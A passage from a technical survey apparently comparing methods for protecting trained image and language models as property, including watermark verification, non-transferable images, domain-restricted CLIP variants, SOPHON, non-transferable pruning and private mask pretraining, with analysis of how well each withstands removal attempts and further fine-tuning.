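Someone hiding a copied model could also add noise to the scores of all classes except the top one, which leaves the predictions unchanged. In the noise test by Yang and colleagues, the match rate fell to between 86% and 89%. They rightly count this as a success for SWAP, but the rate is close to the 84% that a test on 100 images needs. Slightly more noise could hide the copy, unless the verifier submitted many more images or accepted a larger distance.

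Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the mark by further training. After an attacker trained the model for five passes over the data to embed four different names, the original order still appeared for at least 99.2% of images. But the attacker's order appeared for about 97% to 99%, so both parties could show a mark. The owner would have to prove that their mark came first, for example by registering the prompt and its order with a trusted third party at a recorded time.

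In a seemingly harder test, the attacker knew the owner's names and trained with the sign of the order term reversed. The mark survived completely, but this may be an artefact of the loss. Once the gaps between the names exceed $\varepsilon$, the order term is zero and stays zero under small changes to the prompt, so it provides no gradient even with its sign reversed. An attacker who knew the names could instead use the original loss with the names in the opposite order, which would directly counteract the mark. Yang and colleagues did not report that attack.

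### Images that only one model can read

Unlike the methods above, which change a model, *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) changes the images so that only one chosen model can read them. These altered images, called non-transferable examples, are meant to protect whoever releases them, such as a hospital that wants its scans to work with only one diagnostic model.

The method uses input changes that don't affect the output of a network's first layer. Suppose a first layer only adds two pixel values. Raising one pixel by 5 and lowering the other by 5 leaves the sum unchanged, but changes the output of a different model that computes the difference between the pixels by 10. Real first layers allow many more such changes. ResNet-50's first layer turns each patch of 147 numbers into 64, so at least 83 independent directions of change have no effect on its output.

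To find these directions, the owner of the data needs the first layer's weights, written as a matrix $W$. A singular value decomposition of $W$ lists independent directions in the input and how strongly the layer responds to each. The method keeps the directions with the weakest responses as the columns of a matrix $V$ and adds random noise along them:

$$
\tilde{x} = x + Vz, \qquad W\tilde{x} = Wx + WVz \approx Wx
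$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $z$ is a list of random numbers. No training is necessary, and altering an image takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

Altering ImageNet images for ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy only from 80.3% to 80.2%, while four other networks scored at most 0.1% on them. The method worked least well for SwinV2, whose own accuracy fell from 80.9% to 71.7%. The other networks still correctly classified between 4% and 13% of the images altered for it. The method also worked between two vision-language models on questions about images. InternVL3, the chosen model, stayed at 72.6%, while Qwen2.5-VL fell from 78.8% to 18.3%.

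Ordinary image processing can make the protected images less usable even for the chosen model. With a ViT-B network on CIFAR-10, saving them as JPEGs at quality 75 lowered the chosen model's accuracy from 98.8% on clean images to 68.4%.

Wang and colleagues let attackers retrain five networks on altered images with the correct labels, and all five stayed near chance. However, the attackers made only three passes over the data at one learning rate. The chosen model can read such images, so a better training run might produce another network that can. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who estimates the noisy directions could filter out some of the noise.

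Wang and colleagues did not test their method on CLIP, where it has an obvious problem. Prompt-based methods such as CoOp and IP-CLIP keep CLIP's first layer, so noise that is harmless to the adapted model is equally harmless to the public CLIP it came from. Anyone who obtained the altered images could classify them with the free base model. To prevent this, the owner would need an encoder with a substantially different, private first layer. Even then, the method would control only images altered before release, and the model would still work on any other image a customer gave it.

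## Whether a restriction survives further training

The accuracies reported for IP-CLIP, AoD-IP and the other restricted models were measured before any further training by customers. A customer who has the files can train the model further, which takes only minutes for a model of CLIP's size. This may undo the restriction, depending on the method. Whether that matters depends on what else the customer can get.

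### Query access, restricted weights and the base model

If the model runs on the owner's server, users can only send images and receive answers, so they can't train the weights further. The owner can also keep IP-CLIP's class vectors private, return "unauthorised" without the scores of the real classes when AoD-IP rejects an image, and cancel a credential. A built-in restriction is therefore safest on a server, but the owner also needs it least there, because a separate filter would do much the same. Hong and colleagues list as an open problem whether users who can't retrain a model can still get round its restriction.

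When a model is served remotely, the owner pays for the hardware, customers have to send their images to someone else, and the product stops working without a connection. *Non-transferable Pruning* gives the example of a smart camera with a face recognition model on board. Whoever buys the camera can get full access to the model and retrain it for another purpose, such as making deepfakes.

A customer with the restricted weights can train them on any images. If the owner has never released the original, unrestricted network, the protection depends on how well the restriction withstands that training. If the original is public, as CLIP is, the customer can train that instead.

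### What a public base model leaves to withhold

Suppose a restriction works perfectly and nothing can undo it. Let $A_{\text{adapted}}$ be the accuracy that the owner's model would have on the unauthorised domain without the restriction, and $A_{\text{other}}$ the best accuracy that the user can get there without the owner's model. The restriction then withholds

$$
\max(0,\ A_{\text{adapted}} - A_{\text{other}})
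$$

percentage points. The unauthorised drop, which papers report instead, leaves $A_{\text{other}}$ out.

The reported drop in accuracy can be much larger than the accuracy a restriction withholds. A MaPLe prompt trained on ImageNet photographs scores 49.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. An owner who reduced this to 0.1% could report a drop of 49.1 points on the unauthorised domain. But an unauthorised user could get 48.2% on the same drawings from public CLIP with 80 averaged templates, so the restriction would withhold only one point.

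A restriction can withhold more accuracy when the images are specialised. On EuroSAT's satellite images, CLIP scores 42.2% without adaptation and 92.2% after full fine-tuning on 16 images per class. If both scores were the same on another satellite's images, a perfect restriction there would withhold 50 points from a user with no labels. A user with one labelled image for each of the ten classes could fine-tune public CLIP to about 74%, which would reduce the gap to 18 points. The owner's advantage therefore depends on how hard it is for others to get labels, which the restriction can't change.

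A restriction can withhold more if the owner trained the encoder privately, because users can't get the original elsewhere. They can still use public encoders, so the owner can withhold only what the private one does better. IP-CLIP and AoD-IP would not protect a private encoder, because they leave the image encoder unchanged and put the restriction in the small networks that build the prompt. If a hospital group trained its own encoder on private scans and shipped it with such a prompt, every customer would receive the complete, unrestricted encoder. To protect it, the group would have to keep it on a server or build the restriction into the encoder's weights, as NTL and its successors do.

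### How the restrictions in NTLBench held up

Hong and colleagues also used NTLBench to measure how long restrictions in the weights last. They took the small VGG-13 networks they had restricted on CIFAR10 and STL10 and trained them further on 10% of the training data, for up to 50 passes. A network without a restriction or further training scores 65.7% on the unauthorised domain.

The table gives the percentage accuracy on the unauthorised domain. The last three columns show the highest accuracy from the four to six training procedures tried with each kind of data.

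| Method | Before | Labelled authorised images | Labelled unauthorised images | Unlabelled unauthorised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 52.8 |
| CUTI-Domain | 10.7 | 61.0 | 15.9 | 63.8 |
| CUPI-Domain | 11.3 | 60.6 | 58.4 | 43.6 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 63.7 | 53.3 | 42.1 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 60.1 | 72.9 | 56.7 |

No method held up against all three kinds of data. In each method's worst result, NTL is 13 points below the unrestricted network, and the other four methods are within about five points of that network or above it.

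CUTI-Domain's 15.9%, an apparent exception, evidently reflects training that ruined the network, much as Adam ruined CLIP at too high a learning rate. In the runs that retrained CUTI-Domain's whole network on labelled images, accuracy on the authorised domain also collapsed, to between 10% and 13%. An owner can't count on the next user making the same mistake, and labelled images are at least as useful as unlabelled ones because the user can ignore the labels.

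The results with authorised images may worry an owner most, because every paying customer has such images. In earlier tests, NTL and CUTI-Domain withstood training on up to 30% of the authorised data. Four of the five training procedures in NTLBench also had little effect, changing the two methods' accuracy on the unauthorised domain by at most 0.3 points. The fifth raised that accuracy to 44.3% for NTL and 61.0% for CUTI-Domain, while lowering accuracy on the authorised domain by less than four points. A restriction can therefore be called durable only against the kinds of training that someone has tried.

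A defence proposed with that fifth procedure adds a loss term that keeps the model's answers the same when an authorised image changes slightly. AoD-IP and target-free IP-CLIP teach the model to reject slightly altered copies of authorised images, so an owner could not simply add this defence to them.

The benchmark doesn't show how an unrestricted network would do after the same further training, or how a new network would do with the same 10% of the data. SOPHON's 72.9% is higher than the unrestricted network's 65.7%, presumably because it learned something new about the unauthorised images during the further training. With only authorised images, however, the networks could not have learned anything new about the unauthorised domain directly, so most of the recovered accuracy in that column probably comes from ability that the restriction had suppressed but not removed.

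### SOPHON: simulating later training

SOPHON, introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to make a restriction survive further training. Most earlier methods consider only a model's current predictions. Suppose two restricted models both classify 10% of clipart correctly, but five steps of training on clipart would bring one to 60% and the other to 15%. NTL's loss could be identical for both, whereas SOPHON's is lower for the model that would reach only 15%.

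To compute it, the owner copies the current weights $\theta$ and trains the copy for $K$ steps on labelled unauthorised images, as a later user might. Let $\theta_k$ be the copy's weights after $k$ steps, $L_a$ the loss on authorised images and $L_u$ the loss on unauthorised ones. As Hong and colleagues describe it, the aim is to minimise

$$
L_a(\theta) - \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_u(\theta_k)
$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. The owner then discards the copy and adjusts $\theta$ so that the simulated training would have gone worse. The technique comes from meta-learning, where researchers use it to find weights that learn a new task quickly, and SOPHON turns it round.

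In practice, SOPHON replaces the subtracted loss with a target that the model can reach. One version rewards equal probabilities for all classes. The other treats every class except the correct one as right, which could still reveal the correct class. SOPHON trains image-generating models to output zeros.

The simulation takes a lot of computation, since ten simulated steps add roughly ten forward and backward passes to each real update. Hong and colleagues write that SOPHON needs an extremely high number of passes over the data and may still fail against kinds of training it did not simulate. It also needs labelled images from the unauthorised domain, so it offers no protection against a domain the owner hasn't thought of.

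In NTLBench, SOPHON did worst of the five methods after further training on labelled unauthorised images, the situation it was designed for. Part of the reason may be that Hong and colleagues trained every method for at most 50 passes, which is probably too few for SOPHON. Its design also allows the authorised and unauthorised tasks to have different classes, whereas the benchmark requires a network to recognise trucks in one collection and fail on trucks in the other. The poor result is therefore good evidence against using SOPHON for domain restriction with so little training, but weaker evidence against simulating later training in general. SOPHON also reduced authorised accuracy, which was 8.6 points below ordinary training on average over nine collections.

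Wang and colleagues did not train their CLIP version of SOPHON further, so its durability on CLIP is unknown.

### Non-transferable pruning: removing connections

Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero, usually to make it smaller and faster. *Non-transferable Pruning* describes how to choose which weights to zero so that the network stays accurate on the authorised domain but becomes a poor starting point for training on the unauthorised one.

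The loss has three parts:

$$
L = L_a - \min(\beta,\ \alpha L_u) + \gamma F
$$

The first two are the authorised loss and the capped reward for errors that NTL also uses. On their own they could produce a network that confuses the classes consistently, whose features would still help anyone who trains it further. The third part therefore acts on the feature vectors $z_i$ of unauthorised images:

$$
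F = \frac{\sum_c \lVert \bar z_c - \bar z\rVert}{\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\lVert z_i-\bar z_c\rVert}
$$

Here $\bar z_c$ is the mean vector of class $c$ and $\bar z$ is the average of these means. $F$ is large when the classes form tight clusters that are far apart. Suppose each feature vector is a single number, with two clocks at −1 and 1 and two lamps at 9 and 11. The class means are 0 and 10, and $F = 10/4 = 2.5$. If training moves the clocks to 1 and 7 and the lamps to 3 and 9, the classes interleave and $F = 2/12$, or about 0.17. A new final layer would then have little information for telling the classes apart. The paper proves that, for two equally common classes, some network minimises $F$ and makes the classes indistinguishable, but it doesn't prove that training will find that network.

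Training alternates between updating the weights and updating a sparse copy of them. One step lowers $L$ while keeping the weights close to the copy. The next moves the copy towards the weights and sets its small entries to zero. A third set of numbers tracks the remaining difference between the two, and later rounds use it to bring them closer together. In the experiments, training continued until the loss settled or 99% of the weights were zero, and used only 10% of the images from each domain.

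The paper measures durability across training sets of many sizes, which is more informative than a single accuracy. At each size, it compares the pruned network after further training with a new network trained from random weights on the same images. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, with the number of images on a logarithmic scale. A positive score means that, on average across these sizes, the restricted network reaches higher accuracy than the new one.

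On 20 pairs of digit collections with the small network VGG-11, NTL averages 1.04, CUTI-Domain 1.27 and pruning −0.40. These averages are calculated from the paper's results for each pair, though its summary gives −0.54 for pruning. NTL and CUTI-Domain gave the user a head start in all 20 pairs, despite their low initial accuracy, while pruning did so in only four. Pruning's two worst results were between house numbers and synthetic digits, one in each direction. Both collections are in colour and look alike.

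A score below zero has no added benefit for the owner, because a user who finds the pruned network worse than random weights can discard it. The measure also suits CLIP badly, because someone who wants to classify clipart can discard the pruned model and start from public CLIP rather than random weights. A pruned CLIP could therefore get an excellent score even if the restriction barely hinders that user.

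A separate test used one pair of domains, handwritten digits (authorised) and digits scanned from envelopes (unauthorised). Across six settings for further training on 10% of the unauthorised data, CUTI-Domain's accuracy ranged from 7% to 96%, while the pruned network's never exceeded 32%.

Pruning gave less convincing results on larger photographs. The tests used two sets of ten ImageNet classes, one of easily distinguished objects and one of dog breeds. A network pruned for the objects scored 81.7% on them, down from 83.3% before pruning, and reached 43.7% on the dogs, compared with 64.8% for a network trained for that task. A network pruned for the dogs lost six percentage points on them and still reached 68.7% on the objects. The method is also sensitive to its settings, including the level of sparsity, according to the paper.

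*Non-transferable Pruning* tests VGG and ResNet networks but not CLIP. Its experiments include three image networks trained by contrastive learning without labels, and pruning worked less well on these than on a network trained with labels. Two of the three still showed visible class clusters on the unauthorised images. The paper suggests that the contrastive loss itself separates classes more strongly. If so, CLIP would probably be harder to protect than the networks in the main tests, because it also learns from a contrastive loss.

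### Private mask pretraining: hiding which weights were trained

SOPHON and pruning both require the owner to know which tasks later users will want to train the model for. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026; a different group from the one behind IP-CLIP) describes private mask pretraining, which is meant to make a model resist further training on any task. The owner has to use this method from the start of pretraining.

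The owner begins with random weights and runs 500 short training steps to see which weights have the largest gradients. The top 70% form the mask $M$, a list with a 1 for each chosen weight and a 0 for the rest. From then on, training changes only the chosen weights:

$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, M \odot \nabla L(\theta)
$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The other 30% keep their random starting values but still take part in every calculation. The owner publishes all the weights and keeps the mask secret. Someone who trains the model further without the mask also changes the 30%, which the rest of the network has learned to treat as fixed. A trusted customer gets the mask and changes only the weights that the owner trained.

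Wang and colleagues' proof that training without the mask does harm has a gap. They claim that one small step raises the expected pretraining loss by at least $c\eta^2$ for some positive $c$. But their expansion of the loss also contains a term proportional to $\eta$, which they acknowledge can have either sign. At $\eta = 0.001$, $\eta^2$ is a thousand times smaller than $\eta$, so a negative term can easily outweigh the increase. A higher pretraining loss is also weak evidence of failure, since a model can get worse at its old task while learning a new one well.

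The case for the method therefore rests on experiments with two language models, GPT-2 and a 1.1-billion-parameter design called TinyLlama. Wang and colleagues trained each model with and without the mask, then fine-tuned both versions on GLUE, a standard set of English-language tests. The table gives the TinyLlama results in per cent. The averages cover all nine scores in the paper.

| Test | No mask, before | No mask, fine-tuned | Private mask, before | Private mask, fine-tuned |
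|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 50.7 | 83.1 | 50.8 | 76.0 |
| Does a text answer a question? | 50.6 | 79.4 | 50.7 | 63.8 |
| Are two questions equivalent? | 36.8 | 86.5 | 38.7 | 78.2 |
| Average of nine scores | 38.4 | 68.6 | 42.2 | 59.6 |

Private mask pretraining lowered the average score after fine-tuning by nine points. Scores fell on all nine tests, and neither longer training nor other learning rates removed the gap. But fine-tuning without the mask still raised the average by 17 points, compared with 30 for the ordinary model. A user who wants to classify film reviews would get 76% instead of 83%, which would be annoying but is unlikely to make them give up.

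The evidence that the mask leaves the released model's ability intact is weaker. Before fine-tuning, both versions scored close to chance on most of these tests, so there was little ability to lose. Each model had trained on only about 160 million tokens (words or parts of words), which is very little for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The mask's effect on ability might be different in a model that had learned more.

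Fine-tuning with the mask matched or beat fine-tuning without it, but Wang and colleagues say this only partly makes up for the damage, so trusted customers are still left with some of it. A customer could also share the mask, as AoD-IP's customers could share a credential. At one bit per weight, the mask for TinyLlama would take up about 140 MB. The argument that outsiders can't work out the mask relies on the assumption that they don't know what share of the weights it covers, but the paper publishes the default share.

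Wang and colleagues did not test CLIP. An owner could not apply the method to OpenAI's CLIP, which finished training in 2021, and would have to pretrain a new CLIP-style model. The mask restricts later learning on every task, regardless of domain, so the new model would still classify clipart zero-shot. The owner would also have to add a domain restriction, and it is unknown whether the mask would protect it.

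### What the IP-CLIP and AoD-IP papers test

Wang and colleagues warn in the AoD-IP paper that outsiders may fine-tune a model on new data without consent. But neither that paper nor their earlier one on IP-CLIP, supplements included, reports what happens when someone trains a restricted model further.

NTLBench's results don't show whether the restrictions in IP-CLIP and AoD-IP would survive further training. The restrictions it tests are spread through the weights of a small network, while those of IP-CLIP and AoD-IP are in small modules attached to an intact CLIP. These modules could be easier to retrain because CLIP still has all the features they need. But users might have less reason to retrain them, since they can train a new prompt on public CLIP instead.

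A fair test would train three models on the same few unauthorised images: the restricted model, public CLIP and an unrestricted adapted CLIP. If the restricted model then did no better than public CLIP, the owner's labels would have given the user no advantage, and the restriction would have worked as well as it could. If it came close to the unrestricted adapted model and both were well ahead of public CLIP, the user would have recovered what the owner wanted to withhold. The test would need specialised images, because on everyday objects all three models would probably score within a few points of one another.
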